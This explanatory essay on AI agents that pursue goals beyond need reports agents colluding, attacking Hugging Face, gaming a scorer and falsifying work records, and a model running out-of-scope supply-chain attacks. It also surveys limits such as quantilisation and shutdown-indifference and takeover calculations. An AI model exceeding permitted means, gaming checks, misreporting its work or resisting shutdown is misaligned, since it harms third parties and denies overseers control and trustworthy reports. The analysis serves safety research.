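METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

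METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had the answers, because within hours of starting to communicate they had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's account differently, giving the motive as stealing the answers.

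They wanted to know because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. METR believes that OpenAI had never added such a check and that the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make their results appear legitimate. Some tried to alter the records of their work, and METR found small, successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed.

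This resembles Bostrom's million-paperclip machine, except that the machine is almost certain it has succeeded, while the agents thought they would probably fail if they stopped. It is understandable to keep working when you expect an answer to be rejected, but the agents also broke into another company to find out how answers were graded. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will persist and exceed their permitted means when they think a task is unfinished, but much weaker evidence that they can't stop when they are nearly sure it is finished. Many of the runs broke off early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so nobody knows whether these agents would have stopped once they were satisfied.

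The incident illustrates instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had many different tasks, but a general way of fooling the scorer would have helped with all of them, and hundreds of agents worked on finding one. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of the work to others. The agents were in effect acquiring resources, namely helpers, information and access. They had a use for all of these, unlike the collector, which would want resources it had no use for.

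Some agents cooperated by running experiments that could have ruined their own chances, to learn something useful to the others. They may have done this partly because they had little to lose, since an agent that had already seen its flag believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Even so, the hope that copies of a score-seeking system would not work together looks less secure than it did before July.

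METR had better evidence about motives than outsiders usually get. It read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Because there was so much material, the investigators left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also been trying to falsify the same records. The transcripts came only from agents that had joined the message board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined it.

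### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI later compared three OpenAI models in a simulation. It counted how often each model went outside the scope of a security test and carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

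AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model also started with a summary of earlier attempts in which the straightforward approaches had failed. A rate of 29.2% under these conditions doesn't mean that the model would do the same in 29.2% of ordinary jobs.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unclear instructions therefore can't account for all of the original rate, though they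 may account for some of it.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that detects signs of a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can be hurt, or hold back because the simulation may be a test of its conduct.

OpenAI found the opposite in its alignment evaluations as a whole, where Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI figures in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

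| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's flag-finding tasks | Runs with cheating | 12.6% | – |
| AISI's testing with live internet access | Runs with out-of-scope actions | 1 of 35 | – |
| AISI's simulation | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

The figures for Sol alone range from about 3% to 48%, so no single figure represents the model's general tendency to break limits. Each figure depends on what the test forbids, how clearly the test forbids it, and how stuck the model gets.

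Differences in skill may explain part of the disagreement about Astra. A model has to be skilled as well as willing to complete a supply-chain attack, and a less skilled model might try and fail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test on a well-defended simulated network, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run and Sol failed every time. Skill can hardly explain all of the disagreement, though, because some of what AISI recorded, such as posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, takes dishonesty more than technical skill.

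The test on the defended network also gives an idea of how many resources a small goal can use. The models' only objective was to recover one piece of administrator data. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In the terms used for the farm, R* was lower for the more capable model because it needed less time and money to reach the same goal. Greater capability thus gives an agent with a limited task access to drastic means but also reduces its need for them.

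### What a test of scale would need

To test whether a system will try to get more than its task needs, researchers would have to know how much is enough, offer more than that, and keep watching after the work is done. On the farm, they could let the system order up to forty free robots and leave it running for two months after the last berry was picked. Ordering a third robot in June might be a sensible precaution in case another broke down, but ordering a fortieth in September would be much harder to explain.

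Even the fortieth robot wouldn't prove that the system valued robots for themselves, because it might expect another harvest. The researchers would have to offer the system something useless for any job it expected to do, and make it give up berries to get it. A system that kept making that trade would look like the collector. The flag-finding tests don't offer such a trade, and they don't reward or penalise anything an agent might do with another month of computing time once it has the flag. The *BioBlue* tasks continue after the model has enough, but the extra units are only numbers.

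Even if a system had ordered all forty robots, that would have been little evidence of whether it would dismantle planets. As with the keys in the mazes, its behaviour would fit either a goal of getting every robot in the catalogue or a goal of getting as many robots as possible, anywhere. Restraint is also hard to interpret. Present systems can't reach Mercury, so leaving it alone doesn't show what they would do if they could. If researchers offered a system a simulated Mercury and it declined, it might have had no use for the planet, or it might have recognised the test.

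## Ways to limit how far an agent pursues a goal

Developers who can't be sure what goal training has given a robot may still be able to limit how far it pursues that goal. They could change the rule it uses to choose between plans, change what it values, or give it some of what it wants so that it has less reason to take the rest. But a limit is of little use unless training can produce it and the robot keeps it. A robot that could dismantle Mercury could presumably also rewrite its own program to remove the limit, or build other machines without the limit to do its work.

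### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Suppose the farmer sets the picker's threshold at 19 tonnes. Sending one robot brings in only 10 tonnes, so the picker rejects that plan. Sending two has a 98% chance of bringing in all 20 tonnes, which gives an average of at least 19.6. The picker accepts that plan and stops looking. It doesn't need to recount the crates, because an average of 19 tonnes is enough.

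However, a plan to seize every factory in the district and build 10,000 robots also reaches the threshold. A satisficer doesn't rank one acceptable plan above another, so the neighbours' safety depends on which plan it happens to consider first.

Another acceptable plan is to stop being a satisficer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compared the results to expect from two agents with the same utility function U:

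E(U, if the agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if the agent satisfices U)

A satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets a set threshold of expected utility, may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, which a satisficer sometimes fails to do. Maximising would therefore reach the threshold whenever satisficing would, unless other agents punish maximisers. If the task is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest acceptable plan it can find.

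The inequality shows only that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser. A commenter, BruceyB, described a case where it has a reason to become one. Sally, a satisficer whose threshold is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, but gets ten if she refuses them. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and could expect nine, so rewriting herself as a maximiser is the only way to reach her threshold. She could avoid this by committing at the start to a whole strategy that includes refusing the nine, but then she would be acting as a maximiser anyway.

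Other commenters thought Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. His satisficer would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten. An agent that placed no value on paperclips after the ninth would refuse this gamble and make nine. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it still has a reason to keep checking that it has made nine. A threshold on probability, such as a 95% chance of 19 tonnes, would rule out both gambles on tiny chances and endless recounting. But the picker could still reach that threshold by building a second machine that maximises berries, which might continue after the picker was satisfied.

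Training a satisficer is also difficult. Developers could give the same reward for every harvest above 19 tonnes, but a robot trying to pick as many berries as possible would earn that reward too. Penalizing excess would help to distinguish a satisficer from that robot, though the small language models Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested sometimes overshot their targets even when they lost points for it.

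### Choosing at random from trusted actions

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, which limits an agent to things that someone trustworthy might have done. Developers specify a utility function, a fraction q, and a trusted range of actions in which each action has a probability. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the range, and picks one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to its original probability. When q is 1, the agent only imitates the trusted range, and as q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the best action in the range.

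On the farm, the range might be 1,000 equally likely harvest plans that competent managers would use. A 0.1-quantiliser picks one of the best 100. None of the 1,000 plans involves Mercury, so the chosen plan won't either.

The limit on harm follows from how the agent chooses. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted range and Q(a) its probability under quantilisation. The agent discards everything outside the best fraction q, then divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If action a does an amount of harm h(a), which is never negative, then

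Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted range. Suppose the plan that gathers the most berries, out of the 1,000, cuts through the neighbour's fence and does $50,000 of damage, while the others do none.

| Who chooses the plan | Chance of cutting the fence | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| A manager picked at random | 0.1% | $50 |
| A 0.1-quantiliser | 1% | $500 |
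| A 0.01-quantiliser | 10% | $5,000 |
| A maximiser | 100% | $50,000 |

Developers can use this method without knowing which plan is harmful or what kind of harm to look for, which is a great advantage over a list of forbidden actions. However, the task has to be one that trusted people can already do reasonably well. If only one trusted plan in a billion would settle the Riemann hypothesis, q has to be around a billionth for the agent to have a good chance of success, and the limit on harm rises to around a billion times the harm expected from a plan in the trusted range.

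Repeated choices also weaken the limit. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If the picker chose afresh from the best tenth of actions on each of 50 days, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to 10^50 times as likely as it was under human managers. Choosing one plan for the whole season avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives a reasonably fast way to compute the result.

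Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee is useful on the further condition that the utility function may overrate a plan but can't underrate it without limit. Suppose some managers pick fewer berries because they stop to put out wildfires, and the utility function counts only berries. A quantiliser would discard their plans and lose the unmeasured benefit of putting out fires. In such cases, plain imitation or plain maximising can offer a better guarantee.

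Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with faulty scoring. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but scored points for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent kept raising its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers did better than maximisers on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with simply imitating people, they did much better in the hopping task at q = 0.01 but somewhat worse in the other two. The theory guaranteed good results only for pinball, so it doesn't explain this pattern.

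Unlike satisficing, quantilisation gives an agent some protection against handing its work to a maximiser. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will avoid such delegation if it would be bizarre by the standards of the trusted range. Farm managers don't rewrite their own minds, so a quantiliser choosing from their plans wouldn't rewrite its own either. But farm managers do buy machines, and if many of them began to hire AI systems that maximise yield, plans to do so would enter the trusted range and probably rank near the top of it.

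Training can produce something close to quantilisation. Carey kept only the best demonstrations and trained a network to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a similar method, training a system on its own successful attempts, and shows that this strongly discourages actions that were rare in the original behaviour. However, such training may improve the system very little when its choice of action has little influence on success.

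### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models already use a looser limit of this kind. They usually begin with a reference model that has learned to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards. During this training they subtract a penalty for departing from the reference:

reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how differently a new model and an old one distribute probability among actions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, over the actions that the new model takes. For example, if the new model always takes an action that the old model took one time in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a penalty on KL divergence was still the most popular penalty in that kind of training in 2026.

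Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when the probability of a rare action changes greatly. Suppose one action in a million causes a fault in the farm's scoring program, which records a harvest of 10^12 kg. Raising the chance of that action to one in 1,000 adds less than a hundredth of a bit to the divergence but about a billion kilograms to the expected score. A 0.1-quantiliser could raise the chance to at most one in 100,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) examines this weakness and proves that using a different measure, Rényi divergence, can prevent unlimited inflation of the score under certain assumptions about how rare extreme rewards are.

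A second weakness comes from the reference model, which only imitates the people developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and favours simple ones. One explanation of a farmer's behaviour is "always picks carefully". Another is "picks carefully until it snows in July, then does whatever gathers the most berries". If the second takes 30 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a billionth of the weight of the first. Years of records without July snow fit both explanations equally well, so they never reduce that fraction.

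Once it snows in July, an agent penalised for departing from the imitator can switch to gathering berries by any means, which the real farmer would never have done. This switch adds a divergence of only about 30 bits over the rest of the agent's life. More data helps very slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that has yet to happen for the first time.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found that Mixtral, an open language model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours. An agent trained with Mixtral as its reference exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, so a picker of this kind would phone the farmer when it started to snow. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the ideal version,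 so its usefulness is untested.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

An impact penalty lowers the value of any plan that changes the world too much. The difficulty is to measure change without listing everything that matters. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure it by how much an action alters the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Developers choose some auxiliary goals, numbered i, which the agent doesn't actually pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well it could do at goal i if it took action a in situation s and pursued that goal from then on. The penalty compares this with what it could achieve after waiting:

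PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for its real task, λ is the weight on the penalty, and SCALE puts the penalty into convenient units. The vertical bars mean that gaining power counts as much as losing it.

Suppose the picker's auxiliary goals are to store water, stack steel and send radio messages, and that after waiting it could score 100 on each. With two new robots it could score 101, 101 and 100, a total change of 2. If it also seized the local factories, the fighting would damage the reservoir, so it could score only 40 on water, but it could score 180 on steel and 150 on radio, a total change of 190. Let SCALE be 300. Two robots give a 0.999999 chance of a complete harvest, and the factories' sensors would remove nearly all the remaining doubt.

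| Weight λ | Value of using two robots | Value of also seizing the factories | What the picker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.99999899 | 0.99999937 | Seizes the factories |
| 0.1 | 0.9993 | 0.937 | Uses two robots |
| 200 | −0.33 | −126 | Waits, which is worth 0 |

A weight of 0.1 therefore prevents over-verification on this farm. But the right weight depends on how much the agent stands to gain. For the paperclip maker, whose reward from another planet could be 10^20 times its present reward, 0.1 would make no difference.

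The choice of baseline also matters. If the penalty compared each day with the start of the season, the picker would have reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as villagers building a new well. If the penalty compared the world with one in which the picker had never existed, a picker that had put out a fire in the village would have reason to let the village burn later, because it would have burned without the picker. Comparing each action with doing nothing from the present moment avoids both problems, but the baseline then includes the effects of anything the picker has already set in motion, so stopping one of its lorries from rolling into a neighbour's wall would count as an impact.

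The method works surprisingly well in simple simulated environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes agents that completed their tasks and avoided side effects even when the auxiliary goals were random and nobody had told them what counted as a side effect. The method is harder to apply to larger systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original version requires developers to compute the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often the agent will do something unacceptable. The paper's own method accepts other ways of scoring impact and adjusts λ while the system runs to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This suits small, frequent mistakes such as broken crates, but not planetary takeovers, because developers can't let those happen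 repeatedly to find the right λ.

The penalty also doesn't cover successors, because it measures only what the agent itself could do. A picker might build a powerful assistant that took no orders from it. The picker's own ability to stack steel would hardly change, and the assistant would have no penalty to restrain it. To cover successors, developers would have to count the abilities of everything the picker builds and decide which machines that includes.

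### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a way to limit one of the most worrying instrumental goals, avoiding shutdown. His agents have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such a picker would prefer 20 tonnes in 50 days to 19 tonnes in 50 days, but would have no preference between either of these and four tonnes in 10 days.

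Lacking a preference is different from valuing two things equally. An agent that valued the 10-day and 50-day runs equally would choose the longer one if it offered one extra berry. Thornley's agents would still have no preference between them. When results are uncertain, his agents are meant to compare plans separately for each possible run length, without trying to make any length more likely.

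Suppose the picker's two robots gather 400 kg a day for 50 days, but there is a 10% chance that the farmer will switch the picker off after 10 days. Disabling the switch would take the first day. An ordinary maximiser would disable it, because that raises the expected harvest from 18.4 tonnes to 19.6. Thornley's picker compares harvests over the same number of days. Disabling the switch would reduce a 10-day harvest from 4 tonnes to 3.6 and a 50-day harvest from 20 tonnes to 19.6, so the picker leaves the switch alone.

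For the same reason, it wouldn't rewrite itself to value longer runs, since the new version would waste a day on the switch. Successors are harder to handle. If a second machine kept picking after the farmer had switched off the first, its berries would add to the harvest from a 10-day run. The picker would then have a reason to build a machine that nobody could switch off, unless the length of a run also included the time the picker's successors worked.

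Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly as intended. In small grid worlds, they rewarded agents for collecting coins but reduced the reward for run lengths an agent had already chosen often. The agents learned to vary the length at random and still collect coins efficiently within each run. This shows that training can produce this behavior when an agent faces a few clear options, but a capable system would meet many situations where it isn't obvious what counts as a longer run.

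The proposal doesn't limit an agent's use of resources. A paperclip maker with these preferences would still dismantle Mercury if doing so produced more paperclips in a run of a given length. But it wouldn't go out of its way to stop people from switching it off, so their safety would depend on noticing the problem while they could still do so.

### Making an agent cautious about large gains

Another approach is to give an agent a utility function that levels off, like the curve Forethought proposed for wealth. Suppose the value of a harvest of x tonnes is 1 − e^(−x/5). The picker's own 20 tonnes are worth 0.982, and 40 tonnes would be worth 0.9997. If the picker could double its harvest by taking over the farm next door, but would lose everything by failing, it would try only with a chance of success above 98%. A picker that valued every tonne equally would try with any chance above 50%.

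Since this picker's utility curve never becomes completely flat, it would still mine an unguarded asteroid for one more berry. Caution can even lead an agent to acquire more resources. A picker with a 5% chance of losing its crop to hail values a secure roof highly, because it much prefers a certain harvest to a gamble on a larger one.

An agent with this kind of utility has good reason to keep it. If it handed its work to a machine that valued every tonne equally, that machine would accept gambles that the agent considers terrible. The agent would therefore prefer successors as cautious as itself, though it might not check them if doing so took too much effort.

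Training an AI to have the right curve is harder, because training usually involves small stakes. An agent that values money according to Forethought's curve, with α at 0.01, rates a guaranteed $10 only about 5% more highly than a 50% chance of $20. Many other curves would produce nearly the same choices at that scale but completely different ones when the prize was a planet. Developers could describe gambles with enormous prizes and train the system to refuse them, but it might learn only how to answer questions about imaginary gambles. They would also have to decide whose gains the curve applies to, because a million copies of an AI, each satisfied with $1,000, would want a billion dollars in total.

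### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

All of these limits require developers to build a particular disposition into the agent. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, instead starts from whatever unintended preferences training has already produced. Some of these may take very little to satisfy, such as a score-seeking AI's wish for full marks. The proposal compares them to hunger, which most people satisfy honestly, though they might steal food if they had no other way to get it.

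Developers first have to find out how much is enough to satisfy the AI. For a typical task, they choose a neutral outcome, such as an average score, that the AI gets if they catch it undermining their control. They also choose a satisfaction level, for example 0.99. Then they experiment to find a reward that the AI values about as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of what it most wants among the things they can easily provide and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. The experiments have to be honest, so developers must actually give the rewards they offer. After repeating this for different kinds of task, they give the AI the appropriate reward whenever it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

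If all of the AI's unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, it should prefer cooperation as long as

P(takeover succeeds) < satisfaction level × P(developers keep their promise)

where each probability is the AI's own estimate. Suppose the picker counts full marks as 1 and the neutral outcome as 0. If it expected an ordinary day's work to earn 0.6, it might try to seize the scoring program with anything above a 60% chance of success. With a guaranteed 0.99 and 90% trust in the farmer, it would need a chance above 89%. Trust therefore matters as much as generosity, and a farmer who broke the promise even occasionally would lose much of the benefit.

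Finding out what an AI wants may be the largest practical obstacle at present. When a version of the procedure was tried on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. The denials may have been accurate, or the model may have treated such preferences as something to be ashamed of. Two trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

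The method also assumes that the AI's wants are separate for each task. A wish for a high score today fits that assumption, but a wish for developers to store the model's weights permanently does not. The developers will either store them or not, so they can't honestly offer a different outcome in every experiment.

Satisfying an AI might make it try less hard, though the author thinks a small amount of further training could fix this. A more serious danger is that the payments could free the AI to pursue something worse. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for long-term power, satisfying the 90% leaves the desire for power as the main influence on what it does. The same problem arises for the picker with a faint liking for iron once the harvest is done, but here the developers bring it about sooner by satisfying the AI's main desires themselves. Fear of losing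 the payments would still give such an AI a reason not to get caught.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the procedure does not protect against ambitions that an AI keeps hidden. No payment would satisfy the collector either, so developers would still need other ways to detect such goals. Even an AI with modest wants might take control once it became vastly more powerful than humanity. A picker that was 99.9% sure of success would risk little by trying, and if it succeeded, it would no longer have to rely on the farmer's promise.
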